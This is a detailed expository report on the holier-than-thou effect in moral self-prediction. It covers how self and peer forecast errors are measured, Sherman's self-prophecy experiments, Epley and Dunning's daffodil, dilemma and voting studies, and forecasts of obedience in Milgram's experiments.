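# Overestimating One's Own Moral Behavior While Predicting Others Accurately

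## Two forecasts and one fact: how the error is measured

People tend to be too optimistic when they predict their own moral behavior. More students say they will give to a charity drive, cooperate with a stranger or vote next month than go on to do it. Their predictions about other people are often much more accurate. Psychologists call this pattern the holier-than-thou effect. In *The paradox of knowing*, an overview of some twenty years of laboratory work on the mistakes people make about themselves, Dunning (2013) concludes that most of us understand other people better than we understand ourselves.

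A survey alone can't show whether people overestimate themselves or underestimate others. Suppose most students at a university say they are more likely than the typical student there to hand in a lost wallet. Some of them must be mistaken, because the other students are the same people who are answering. They may think too well of themselves, or they may judge themselves accurately and think too badly of everybody else. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, described this ambiguity and ran experiments that traced most of the error to people's views of themselves. Sproesser, Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2015), in *I Eat Healthier Than You*, a study of the meals people choose for themselves and for an average peer, add that both views can be wrong at once, so researchers have to ask about each one separately.

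### Two errors and a gap

In the usual design, participants get a description of a situation and predict what they will do (the self-forecast) and what their peers, or a typical peer, will do (the peer forecast). The researchers then put comparable people into the real situation and measure the share who perform the behavior (the actual rate).

One count is enough to check both forecasts. As Sproesser and colleagues point out, the average behavior of everyone's peers is simply the average behavior of everyone. If half the students hand in the wallet, the self-forecasts ought to average 50 percent, and so should the peer forecasts. Three subtractions follow:

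- Self-error is the average self-forecast minus the actual rate.
- Peer error is the average peer forecast minus the actual rate.
- The self-peer gap is the average self-forecast minus the average peer forecast, which works out the same as self-error minus peer error.

We can conclude little from the gap between the two forecasts alone. In an invented example, students at four universities put their own chance of handing in a lost wallet at 80 percent on average, and a typical student's at 50 percent. Researchers then leave wallets around all four campuses.

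| University | Actual rate | Self-error | Peer error | Self-peer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | +30 points | 0 | 30 points |
| B | 80% | 0 | −30 points | 30 points |
| C | 65% | +15 points | −15 points | 30 points |
| D | 35% | +45 points | +15 points | 30 points |

Students at all four campuses give the same questionnaire answers, and only the wallet results distinguish them. Students at A overestimate their own behavior but predict others accurately. Those at B predict themselves accurately but underestimate others. At C, they overestimate themselves and underestimate others. At D, they overestimate everyone, themselves most of all.

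The meaning of a positive self-error depends on whether the act is good or bad. For a good act, such as handing in a wallet, it means that people expected to behave better than they did, and for a bad one, such as cheating on a test, it means that they expected to behave worse.

Writers use "holier-than-thou effect" for different quantities. Dunning defines it as a gap between forecasts, in which people predict that they are far more likely than their peers to do the decent thing. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, define it by self-error, meaning that more people say they would act morally than actually do. The most useful definition requires both a gap between the self-forecast and the peer forecast and an error that lies mainly in the self-forecast. Of universities A and B, only A shows the effect in this sense.

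The mistake shows up only in the group's figures, which don't show that any particular student is wrong. A student who hands in every wallet is right to predict that they will behave better than average.

The wording of the question can also make people appear to overestimate themselves when they don't. A hundred students might each have a 60 percent chance of handing in a lost wallet, and know it. If researchers ask for a probability, all of them say 60 percent, about 60 hand in the wallet, and the self-error is roughly zero. If researchers ask "will you or won't you?", all of them say "I will", because that is the more likely outcome. The self-forecast is then 100 percent and the self-error about 40 points, even though every student judged their own chances correctly. A percentage estimate about other people doesn't have this problem, so a study that asks a yes-or-no question about oneself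 and a percentage question about others may exaggerate the difference in accuracy between the two forecasts.

### Getting the level right and telling people apart

So far, "accurate" has meant that the average forecast is close to the actual rate, which this report calls level accuracy. Forecasts can also be judged on discrimination, which is how well they separate the people who will act from the people who won't. A set of forecasts can do perfectly on one of these measures and fail completely on the other.

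In another invented example, ten office workers predict whether they will donate at a blood drive. Four say there is a 95 percent chance they will, and the other six say 70 percent, so the average self-forecast is 80 percent. The four who said 95 percent all donate and the other six do not, so the actual rate is 40 percent and the self-error is 40 points. The forecasts imply twice as many donors as there were, but they perfectly distinguish who will donate, since every donor gave a higher number than every non-donor. Subtracting 40 points from each forecast would correct the average without changing the ranking.

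A visitor who knows only that about 40 percent of staff usually donate would give each of these ten people a 40 percent chance of donating. These forecasts have perfect level accuracy but no discrimination.

Statisticians who build medical risk models distinguish the same two qualities. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe two British models for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease that ranked patients about equally well, scoring 0.776 and 0.771 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The higher-scoring model overestimated risk. Under the standard treatment threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for the other model.

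This matters because "people predict others better than themselves" could be a claim about either quality. Dunning uses correlations from a voting study to answer the defense that, even if people are overconfident, those who say they will vote are much likelier to do so than those who say they won't, and an outsider couldn't sort them so well. A correlation of 0 would mean no relation between forecast and act, and 1 a perfect one. People forecasting their own voting reached .51, while peers who had read five scant pieces of information about a person's view of the election reached .48. This near tie removes most of the advantage one might expect people to have in predicting themselves, but it doesn't show that peers predict better.

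The comparison was possible only because those peers made forecasts about particular people. A forecast about "the typical student" is a single number, so however accurate it is, it can't distinguish one student from another. When researchers report that people predicted their peers well, they usually mean that the predictions were close to the group's average.

### Whom to observe

The obvious way to check a self-forecast is to follow up with the person who made it. Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, did this with shoppers leaving a hardware store, who estimated their chances of finishing a home or garden project within 30 days. Matching each forecast to its outcome lets researchers measure discrimination as well as level accuracy. But some participants are lost along the way, and the team got results from 130 of the 192 shoppers who had agreed to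 a second interview. The missing shoppers had initially given much the same answers as the rest, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that they finished as many projects.

The error is also hard to measure because making a forecast can change what the forecaster does. *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) describes an experiment that the psychologist Steven Sherman published in 1980. Sherman asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49 percent said they would. When the request came later, 31 percent of these forecasters agreed, compared with 4 percent of people who had not made a prediction.

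The self-error was 18 points when measured against the forecasters' own later behavior, and 45 points when measured against people who had not been asked to predict. The choice of comparison group can also change whether forecasts about peers look accurate. If Sherman's subjects had guessed that 30 percent of other people would agree, their guess would have looked almost exactly right next to the 31 percent of forecasters who agreed, but far too high next to the 4 percent who agreed without first being asked to predict.

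Sherman's numbers are an extreme case. Greenwald and colleagues tested the same effect on voting in the 1984 US presidential election. All 32 students asked for a prediction said they would vote, and between 81 and 88 percent did, depending on how one counts a few unconfirmed claims. Among 28 students who made no prediction, between 57 and 64 percent voted. A companion experiment on registering to vote found a smaller difference that could easily have been chance. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests and found a small average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. The effect was larger for socially desirable behavior, for easy behavior and among students. Much of the research on moral forecasting asks students about socially desirable acts, so asking for a prediction probably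 changes behavior more in those studies than the average suggests.

For good deeds, at least, the direction of the distortion is known. Forecasters who try to live up to their predictions reduce their own self-error, so if they still fall short, the error would probably have been larger had they not made a forecast. The distortion also affects discrimination, though less visibly. Suppose people who say they will vote do so partly because they said it, and people who say they won't vote stay home for the same reason. The correlation between forecast and act then rises even though nobody knows themselves any better. Yamaguchi (山口) calls this the self-generation of predictive validity in *反応性の問題と予測妥当性の自己発生*, a Japanese paper on how asking about a behavior in a survey disturbs it.

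Researchers can instead collect forecasts from one group and observe the behavior of another. Dunning describes exposing "an equivalent set of respondents" to the real situation. The people observed have made no forecast to live up to and have had no advance warning, which is essential if the situation involves a staged accident or a hidden temptation. However, researchers can't match individual forecasts to individual acts. They can say that the forecasters as a group were 30 points too high, but not which of them were wrong, and they can't measure discrimination at all.

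This comparison requires the two groups to be equivalent. Random assignment is the best guarantee, since volunteers for a questionnaire may differ from people who walk past a collection box. Chance also affects the result. If 25 of 50 observed people hand in the wallet, the true rate for people like them could plausibly be from about 36 to 64 percent. A self-error of 30 points is too large for that uncertainty to explain, but a peer error of 5 points cannot be distinguished from zero, or from 10 or 15. "Accurate about others" therefore often means that any error was too small for a small sample to detect.

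Some researchers use both designs. *From Self-Prediction to Self-Defeat* first compared forecasts and behavior in negotiations across separate studies, then checked the mismatch within a single sample. Another solution, in effect Sherman's, is to follow up the forecasters and also observe a group who never forecast anything.

Researchers need to observe the behavior directly, whichever group they choose. Helion, Ulichney and colleagues (2023), in *When thinking you are better leads to feeling worse*, surveyed 1,023 members of an American university community early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Respondents thought they were doing more than their peers to stop the spread, and the peers' own reports showed that they overestimated the difference. This is decent evidence that respondents misjudged how they compared with others, but it can't show whether they overestimated their own behavior, because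 the comparison relies on self-reports, which may all be inflated.

### Forecasts of acts and ratings of character

A much larger body of research asks people to rate what they are like in general, rather than how they would act in a particular situation. Its central finding is the better-than-average effect, in which most people rate themselves above the average person. The effect is large and well established: Zell and colleagues pooled 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants and found a difference of 0.78 standard deviations in favor of the self. The term covers both overrating oneself and underrating others. Many of the studies can't distinguish the two, because they use a single scale from "much less than average" to "much more", which combines people's views of themselves with their views of others.

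Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, draw a related distinction for test scores. Overestimation is thinking that one's score is higher than it is, and overplacement is wrongly thinking that one beat the others. They show that people can do either without the other. They also note that a majority can be above average when a few very low scores pull the average down, although a majority can never be above the median.

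Ratings of moral traits are even harder to check, because there may be nothing to check them against. When Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, asked people how honest they were on a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was 5.93 for themselves and 4.44 for the average person. No count could show what the right number was. The word "honest" is also loose enough for everyone to be right by their own definition. One person calls herself honest because she never lies to her friends, another because he declares all his income to the tax office, and each may be above average in that respect. A wallet on a library floor leaves much less room for this, because the student either hands it in or doesn't, and researchers can count how many do.

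## Giving, cooperating and voting: the experiments that established the pattern

In one of three experiments he published in 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman found that far more people said they would agree to collect for charity than agreed when asked. According to Yamaguchi (山口), callers picked people at random from a city's telephone directory and asked 46 of them to predict whether they would help, and 22 said they would. Three days later, a different caller, who pretended to have no connection to the first, made the request for real, and 14 of the 45 people reached agreed. Of another 46 people who got the request without an earlier call, only two agreed.

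In the other two experiments, Sherman made requests that people would rather refuse. Of 17 women at a university, five said they would write an essay in favor of banning visitors of the opposite sex from the dormitories, regardless of their own views. Two weeks later, five of the 15 forecasters who got the actual request agreed, while 14 of 21 women who had made no forecast did. The third request was to sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone. In their review of this research, *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999) report that 44 percent of forecasters expected to sing and 42 percent did, compared with 68 percent of people who had made no forecast.

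Sherman called these errors self-erasing because the forecasts were badly wrong about people who never made one but much closer for people who did. The essay and song experiments also rule out the explanation that a friendly first call simply makes people more agreeable on the second. In those experiments, forecasting made people less likely to agree, which moved their behavior toward what they had predicted.

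To explain this effect, Sherman suggested, according to Greenwald and colleagues, that people who make a forecast imagine themselves doing the thing and connect it with reasons for doing it, which makes it easier to do later. Greenwald's callers tried to strengthen this process by asking everyone who said they would vote to give their most important reason. Spangenberg and Greenwald put more weight on principle, suggesting that a forecast reminds people of what they think they ought to do, and they adjust their behavior to fit. Sherman used a different caller the second time, so people weren't just keeping up appearances in front of someone who remembered their answer.

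The effect also makes people seem to know themselves better than they do, because making a forecast changes how they later act. Of the 22 people who said they would collect for charity, 13 later agreed to do it, compared with only one of the 23 others whom the second caller reached. Those counts give a correlation of 0.59 between forecast and act (Yamaguchi reports 0.81, which doesn't match them). Yamaguchi calculates that if forecasting had changed nothing, the correlation could not have exceeded 0.22. Only about 4 percent of people would have agreed, although 48 percent said they would, so even if everyone who agreed had earlier said yes, most of the people who said yes would still have refused.

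Later researchers did the same with other acts. Spangenberg and Greenwald collected 11 tests, and the table gives their figures for the eight in which researchers asked about good behavior and counted how many people did it.

| Act | Said they would | Forecasters who did | Non-forecasters who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting for charity | 48% | 31% | 4% |
| Registering to vote, 1984 | 71% | 21% | 9% |
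| Voting for president, 1984 | 100% | 87% | 62% |
| Voting in a close Senate race, 1986 | 100% | 86% | 87% |
| Voting in a minor state primary, 1987 (people who had skipped the previous one) | 83% | 44% | 35% |
| Pledging money to one's old university | 53% | 46% | 46% |
| Going to a health club they had stopped using | 61% | 14% | 7% |
| Not cheating on a take-home quiz | 59% | 51% | 29% |

In every row, more people said they would do the right thing than did it unprompted, with gaps of 7 to 62 points. Forecasting had a much less consistent effect on behavior, with an average correlation of only 0.13 across all 11 tests. The effect vanished in the Senate race, where nearly everyone voted anyway, and among the university's former students, who may have taken the question for a sales pitch. The former students had also received such appeals before and knew fairly well how they would respond.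 Of those who said they wouldn't give, 93 percent didn't.

Some people may never have believed their own forecasts. Among registered voters who seldom voted, 75 percent said they would turn out for the 1987 primary, but only a small share did. Spangenberg and Greenwald suspect that many knew they were unlikely to vote and gave the respectable answer to a stranger on the telephone. If so, part of the measured error in self-prediction comes from politeness, and we can learn little from it about what people privately expect of themselves.

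### Adding the forecast about other people

The figures in the table cover only the forecasters themselves, so they don't show whether the same people would have been equally optimistic about others. Epley and Dunning asked students at Cornell University to predict both their own behavior and other people's.

Their best-known experiment concerned Daffodil Day, an annual flower sale on the Cornell campus for the American Cancer Society. According to Dye's (2010) ABC News column, *Science Behind 'Holier-Than-Thou'*, Epley asked about 250 students in a classroom a month before the sale whether they would buy a daffodil. A couple of days after the sale, the researchers asked the same class who had bought one. Dunning reports that 83 percent had said they would buy a flower and that the students had expected 56 percent of their peers to, but only 43 percent did. The students therefore overestimated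 their own buying by 40 percentage points and their peers' by 13.

The students overestimated each other by 13 points, about a third as much as they overestimated themselves. Dunning told Dye that the 43 percent was close to what the students had said about others, but if roughly 250 students answered the second time, chance would explain an error of only about 6 points in either direction.

The researchers went back to the same class that had made the forecasts, so forecasting may have led a few students to buy daffodils. Yamaguchi gives reasons to think the number was small. The effect seems to depend on a one-to-one conversation and a short delay. When Yamaguchi asked students whether they would attend the following week's class, those who told an interviewer showed the self-erasing pattern, but those who filled in a questionnaire as a group didn't, whether or not they signed it. But health-club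 members who had made a forecast went about twice as often as others over the next six months, so a month's delay doesn't rule out an effect. If the survey did raise sales, or if some students claimed a flower they hadn't bought, the true figure was below 43 percent and both errors were larger than they appear.

Another of the experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to betray the other. Suppose both get $3 if they cooperate and $1 if they betray each other. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player earns more by betraying, whatever the other does ($5 instead of $3, or $1 instead of nothing), but both earn less if they both betray than if they both cooperate.

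In Epley and Dunning's version of the prisoner's dilemma, participants expected 64 percent of others to cooperate, but 84 percent said they would do so themselves. In fact 61 percent cooperated, so participants overestimated their own cooperation by 23 points and their peers' by 3. In the flower sale, a student who meant to buy a daffodil might never have passed a seller or might have had no cash that day, but every player in the dilemma had the chance to cooperate.

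Cornell University News Service's press release *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001) describes the other two experiments. In one, students received $5 for taking part and could give some of it to charity. Forecasters said they would give about half and that other students would give about $1.80. The average gift was $1.53. Charities received $19.89 in total, and would have received $31.72 if people had been as generous as they forecast. Dividing $19.89 by $1.53 gives just 13 people, and dividing $31.72 by 13 gives an average self-forecast of $2.44. Forecasts were therefore 91 cents too high for the forecasters themselves and about 27 cents too high for other students.

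Gifts could range from nothing to $5. If they typically differed from the average by around $1.50, then with only thirteen people, chance alone could move the average by 80 or 90 cents either way. That is about as large as the error in people's predictions about themselves, and about three times the error in their predictions about their peers. This experiment can't show on its own that people predict others accurately.

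In the remaining experiment, students could either do a long, unpleasant task themselves or assign it to someone else and do an easier one. For some students, the other person was a fellow student. For others, it was a ten-year-old girl who would presumably struggle with the task. Many forecasters said they would take the unpleasant task, especially to spare the girl. Most students who faced the real choice took the easier task, and they were just as likely to do so when the other person was the girl as when it was a fellow student.

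The experiments with the dilemma, the gift and the unpleasant task probably observed a separate group, as the laboratory usually did, although the press release is vague about this. If so, Sherman's effect did not influence the actual rates.

Epley and Dunning also studied voting. In a large psychology class, 90 percent of the students eligible to vote in a coming US presidential election said they would. Each then gave another student some information about themselves, such as how interested they were in the election. From this, the other students predicted that 67 percent would vote, and 61 percent did. Dye reports different figures from an experiment before a November election. In that experiment, 84 percent of students said they would vote, the students expected about 67 percent of their peers to, and 68 percent did. These were probably separate groups of students, since Dunning writes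 of "voting studies" in the plural.

The voting study, which produced the 90 percent figure, very probably appeared in *The mixed blessings of self-knowledge in behavioral prediction*, which Epley and Dunning published in 2006. Dunning's summary instead lists both it and the prisoner's dilemma study as "Study 2" of the 2000 paper. But that paper's abstract lists four experiments on the accuracy of the two forecasts, and the studies of the daffodils, the dilemma, the gift and the unpleasant task already make four. The paper's other two experiments tested whether people use base rates. The abstract mentions generous and selfless acts but not voting. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, cites the two papers together for a list of acts that includes voting in a presidential election and maintaining a romantic relationship.

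| Act | Self-forecast | Peer forecast | Actual | Self-error | Peer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% | +40 points | +13 points |
| Cooperating in the dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% | +23 points | +3 points |
| Giving from a $5 fee | $2.44 | $1.80 | $1.53 | +$0.91 | +$0.27 |
| Voting (Dunning's figures) | 90% | 67% | 61% | +29 points | +6 points |
| Voting (Dye's figures) | 84% | 67% | 68% | +16 points | −1 point |

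In all five rows, the students predicted their peers' behavior more accurately than their own. Their peer forecasts were still slightly too high in four rows, which suggests they were mildly optimistic about each other rather than cynical, and very optimistic about themselves.

Part of the difference could still come from the wording, if the students answered yes or no about themselves and rounded a slight likelihood up to a yes. If 83 out of a hundred students each have a 52 percent chance of buying a flower, the other 17 have no chance, and all of them know their own chances, then 83 will say yes and about 43 will buy one, which matches the daffodil result. This is far-fetched, since it requires nearly every student to be about as likely to buy a flower as not. The same explanation is less far-fetched for the dilemma. If 84 people each have a 70 percent chance of cooperating and 16 have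 a 14 percent chance, 84 will say yes and about 61 will cooperate.

The $5 experiment largely avoids the problem, because forecasters named an amount. They still predicted that they would give about 60 percent more than people actually gave, but that others would give only 18 percent more. Unfortunately, the experiment with the best question had only 13 donors.

### Picking out who will vote

Those comparisons all concern averages. In Dunning's figures, people were only slightly better at distinguishing voters from nonvoters when predicting their own behavior (a correlation of .51) than were peers who had read five facts about them (.48).

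If the correlation of .51 comes from the class in which 90 percent said they would vote and 61 percent did, the students can't have answered just yes or no. In a class of 100 with those percentages, at least 29 of the students who said yes didn't vote. Even if none of the ten who said no voted either, the correlation would be only .42. The students must have given a finer answer, such as a rating of how likely they were to vote, which is a fairer test of what they knew. Sherman's effect may also have raised the correlation.

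The peers reached .48 using facts supplied by the students they were judging, so the figure doesn't show that outsiders understand us without our help. These facts included how interested the student was in the election and how pleased they would be if their candidate won, which people know best about themselves. The students did have useful self-knowledge, but a stranger who read five pieces of it could pick out the voters almost as well as the students could, and came much closer to the total number who voted.

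Outsiders can also learn something from how people answer. Two studies of campaign calls, whose abstract appears in MindBlog's *predicting whether you are going to vote* (2016), looked at citizens who told callers that they would vote. Most of them did not. In the first study, with 4,463 people, those rated "100% likely to vote" by callers were twice as likely to vote as those rated unlikely to. A second study with 3,064 people found the same. Everyone in this comparison had given the same answer about themselves, so their own forecasts couldn't separate voters from nonvoters, but the callers' impressions could. This doesn't show that the callers knew these people better than they knew themselves, because someone who said yes reluctantly might have admitted to a 40 percent chance if the caller had asked for a number.

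People can also predict each other's choices to some extent in the prisoner's dilemma. In a 1993 experiment by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, participants met briefly, knowing they would play the game afterwards, and then predicted each other's choices better than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) replicated this in three studies. Beating chance is a weak standard, but Epley and Dunning's participants could not have met it because they gave a single percentage for everyone.

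Acquaintances sometimes predict how things will turn out for a person better than that person does. Dunning cites research in which roommates and parents were more accurate than students themselves at predicting how long the students' romances would last. In other work, ratings by supervisors and peers predicted surgical residents' final exam performance and naval officers' early promotions better than self-ratings did. None of these outcomes is a moral act, though, and the navy result is less surprising than it sounds, because promotion depends on what other people think of an officer, which they are well placed to know.

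### Replications, samples and small good deeds

No direct replication of Epley and Dunning's experiments seems to have appeared since 2000. This matters because published findings often fail to replicate. In a 2026 study by Tyner and colleagues, discussed on the research-reliability website Replication Index, only about half of the originally significant claims replicated successfully.

The gap in the record matters more for peer forecasts than for self-forecasts. Several groups of researchers have found that people overestimate their own good behavior, for acts as different as going to the gym and voting in a primary. The campaign-call studies found the same in thousands of citizens, so it would be surprising if all of these results were a fluke. There is much less evidence that people predict their peers accurately. For the acts in this group of experiments, it comes mainly from studies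 by Dunning and collaborators, which used students as subjects and, in at least one case, very few of them.

*Self-interest Is Overestimated* describes two registered replications of a related 1998 study by Miller and Ratner, with about 800 people each in the United States and Britain. Participants overestimated how much the offer of payment would affect other people's willingness to give blood, by a little under 0.6 standard deviations in both countries. The researchers compared these estimates with what others said they would do, not with how many gave blood, so the result doesn't show that participants were too cynical about actual behavior. If people misjudge their own willingness to give blood as they misjudge their willingness to buy daffodils, the estimates may have been closer to the truth than the stated intentions were. In *Revisiting the moral forecasting error*, Bø and Sjåstad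 (2024) replicated an experiment on cheating in which the original researchers had found the opposite error.

The students in Epley and Dunning's experiments all came from one selective American university and were judging people much like themselves. Anyone who had been on campus for a previous Daffodil Day had also seen roughly how many people carried a flower. Forecasts about strangers in an unfamiliar situation might be much less accurate. The tendency to overestimate oneself may also vary by culture, since Dunning reports less of it in more collectivist cultures.

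The experiments also cover a narrow range of acts. Most are small good deeds that take a few dollars or a few hours, and Dye asks whether voting or buying a flower has much to do with morality at all. People can fail to do such things for reasons largely unrelated to their character. Greenwald and colleagues mention the time and effort involved, more attractive alternatives and missing the chance.

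In later experiments, described in Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?*, Nadav Klein and Epley found that people don't necessarily think they are holier than others, but do think they are less evil. If that carries over to forecasts, the gap between what people expect of themselves and of others should be wider for a cruel or dishonest act than for a good deed such as buying a daffodil for charity.

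## Obeying orders and staying silent: where people misjudge others too

The Cornell students came within about 13 percentage points when they predicted how many of their peers would buy a daffodil, cooperate or vote. People predict others' behavior much less accurately when someone in authority asks for a harmful act. They still expect better of themselves than of others, but they are far too optimistic about both.

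### Milgram's forecasters

In 1961 the psychologist Stanley Milgram began a series of experiments at Yale University on how far people would go in hurting a stranger if an authority told them to. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes one with 40 men from the New Haven area who had volunteered for a study of memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an accountant posing as another volunteer the "learner". The learner was strapped to a chair in the next room, and the teacher was told to give him an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The machine, which gave no real shocks to the learner, had 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts, with labels that ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX".

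At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, then went silent. Whenever a teacher hesitated or refused, the experimenter gave up to four set replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on", and ended the session only if the teacher still refused after the fourth. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 teachers (65 percent) went all the way to 450. Many of the 40 sweated, trembled and stuttered as the shocks got stronger.

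Milgram gave a detailed description of the procedure to 14 Yale seniors, all psychology majors, and asked them to predict how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. On average they expected 1.2 percent to reach the last switch, and the most pessimistic student said 3 percent. Colleagues whom Milgram asked informally thought that few people, if any, would go past the switches marked "Very Strong Shock", which end at 240 volts.

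The most famous forecast came from 40 Yale psychiatrists. According to *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999), they predicted that 0.125 percent of people, or one in 800, would obey fully. Milgram wrote to a colleague that they had been very certain of this and were wrong by a factor of 500. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram adds that the psychiatrists expected most people to stop by 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out, and only 4 percent to reach 300. That describes a version of the experiment in which the teacher could hear the learner's voice. In one such version, 82.5 percent went past 150 volts and 65 percent went to the end.

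In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram says he collected the predictions before the experiments. But in his letter from September 1962, he calls the psychiatrists' survey recent, and the experiments had ended in May. The order makes little difference to the result, because any psychiatrists who had heard rumors of what happened would presumably have predicted more obedience.

The seniors' forecast was about 64 points too low, five times as large as the error about daffodils. The experiment included only 40 men, so the true obedience rate for people like them could plausibly be from about 50 to 78 percent, but even the bottom of that range is nearly 50 points above the forecast.

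### What the forecasters knew

Later forecasters did better. Blass describes a 1971 study in which Don Mixon read people the method section of Milgram's paper and asked how 100 American men would behave. The women predicted that 34 percent would obey fully, and the men 44 percent. Both forecasts were still more than 20 points too low, but much higher than one in 800.

Blass gives two other figures that look similar but seem to be percentages of forecasters, not of the people they expected to obey. In one study, 27 percent of people who read a description of the procedure predicted that the teacher would go to the end. In another, 24 percent of a group of Canadian officer candidates predicted full obedience by other Canadians. So about three-quarters of the forecasters picked the wrong outcome for a typical teacher, but we can't tell what rate of obedience they expected.

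Günter Bierbrauer tried to give forecasters a much fuller picture. In experiments he reported in 1974, people either watched a re-enactment of a session or played the teacher in it themselves, and the session ended with the teacher giving the last shock. Even so, the participants estimated on average that only 11.5 percent of people would do the same.

Forecasters may have underestimated obedience because, as Mixon argued, they and Milgram's volunteers were responding to different situations. Bierbrauer told forecasters that the shocks were "painful and potentially dangerous". Milgram's experimenter told volunteers that the shocks could be painful but would cause no permanent damage, and the volunteers were in a Yale laboratory, where they could assume that nobody would let the learner die. When Mixon varied the description, none of the forecasters predicted full obedience if it was clear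 that the learner was in danger, but 90 percent did if the signs of harm were played down.

Milgram's data only partly resolve this. He asked the volunteers to rate how painful the last few shocks had been, on a scale up to 14, and the average was 13.42. So most of them believed they were causing extreme pain, but they could have believed that and still trusted the experimenter that the learner would come to no lasting harm. V. Lee Hamilton, whom Blass quotes, replied to Mixon that even if the volunteers had suspended their doubts, they still did what they were told. That is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't make the forecasts a better test of insight. If a description makes the act sound more dangerous than it seemed in the laboratory, whoever wrote the description is responsible for some of the error. But wording can't account for all of it, because Mixon's forecasters worked from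 Milgram's own account of the procedure and were still 21 to 31 points too low.

The 65 percent figure is also only one result from more than 20 versions of Milgram's experiment, in which obedience ranged from 0 to 92.5 percent, according to FORRT's open textbook *Obedience to Authority*. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6 percent went to the maximum. Obedience depended partly on how close the teacher was to the learner, how far away the experimenter was, and whether a group was pressing the teacher to disobey. Mixon's male forecasters, at 44 percent, almost matched the pooled average only by coincidence, because they had heard about a version in which 65 percent obeyed.

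A person asked about Milgram's experiments in general could therefore defend a wide range of answers, but the psychiatrists' and seniors' forecasts were below nearly all of them. Blass collected replications of the standard set-up, with the learner out of sight, from several countries. The lowest obedience rate was 28 percent, in Australia, still more than 20 times the seniors' forecast.

### How far would you go?

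The forecasts so far were all about other people. In *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2017) asked 564 Polish adults to predict their own behavior too. Participants watched a six-minute video explaining Milgram's procedure but not his results. They then marked the last switch they thought the average person had pressed and the last one they would press themselves. The published averages are 182 volts for the average person and 102 volts for oneself. These averages give the 89 participants who had already heard of Milgram's experiments the same total weight as the 475 who hadn't. Counting every participant equally gives about 167 and 97 volts.

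Mazzocco and Reitler (2025), in *Milgram shock-study imaginal replication*, got much the same answers from 414 adults who read a first-person account of the experiment online. The Jerusalem Post reports that participants expected to quit at around the 7th switch (105 volts on Milgram's machine) and thought the average person would last until about the 12th (180 volts).

| Forecasters | Own last shock | Average person's last shock |
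|---|---|---|
| 475 Poles who had not heard of Milgram's experiments | 94 volts | 161 volts |
| 89 Poles who had | 111 volts | 203 volts |
| 414 adults online | about 105 volts | about 180 volts |

The last shocks given by Milgram's 40 men average 405 volts, calculated from the stopping points he lists. Against that average, the Poles' estimates were about 308 volts too low for themselves and 238 volts too low for others. The peer error is roughly three-quarters the size of the self-error, compared with a third for the daffodils. Politeness might explain some of the self-error, since few people want to tell a researcher that they would torture a stranger, but it seems less likely to explain why people were also too generous about "the average person".

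An average voltage can't be converted into a share of people who obey fully. An average of 225 volts could mean that everyone stopped at 225, or that half refused to give any shock and half went to the end at 450. So the Polish forecasts can't be compared with the psychiatrists' 0.125 percent, and neither can the averages of 216, 225 and 277 volts that Blass cites as signs of better forecasting. "The average person" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the typical person. On that reading the forecasts are even further off, since 65 percent of Milgram's men went to the end and the typical man therefore gave 450 volts.

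Grzyb and Dolinski also asked their Polish participants when people of particular nationalities would stop. They expected the average Pole to stop at 170 volts, the average German at 190 and the average Russian at 241, but the average Frenchman and Englishman at only 134. They weren't simply favoring their own country, since they thought the French and English would refuse sooner than Poles. But they still expected to stop well before any of these groups themselves.

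People who imagine the experiment know things that Milgram's volunteers didn't. From the account in *Basic Instructions for Participants*, Mazzocco and Reitler's forecasters learned all four of the experimenter's replies and that a fourth refusal would end the experiment. They also read that they would start to feel uncomfortable. It is easy to plan to refuse four times, but a volunteer at Yale had to refuse a stern man in a technician's coat without knowing how many refusals it would take to stop.

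The missing pressure helps explain why the forecasts are wrong, but they still count as errors, because people usually have to predict their behavior before they feel the pressure. Telling forecasters the way out in advance is a more serious flaw, because it makes the imagined situation easier to resist than the real one. That difference may account for some of the gap between forecast and behavior.

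### Knowing the result

Milgram's experiments are famous, so the predictions of people who know of them can be compared with those of people who don't. The Poles who knew of the experiments gave predictions for the average person that were 42 volts higher than the other Poles' predictions. Their predictions for themselves were only 17 volts higher, a difference that could be due to chance. They seem to have applied what they learned to people in general but not to themselves.

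This survey is weaker evidence for that than it first appears. With only 89 people in the informed group, the data fit anything from a slight fall in self-forecasts to a rise of nearly 40 volts. The difference between the two increases is borderline statistically significant. People who have heard of Milgram may also differ in other ways, such as education.

Mazzocco and Reitler addressed that last problem by telling half of their participants, just before the forecast, that 65 percent of people in the real study had gone to the final switch. According to The Jerusalem Post, these participants predicted significantly higher shocks for the average person than the uninformed half did, but not for themselves.

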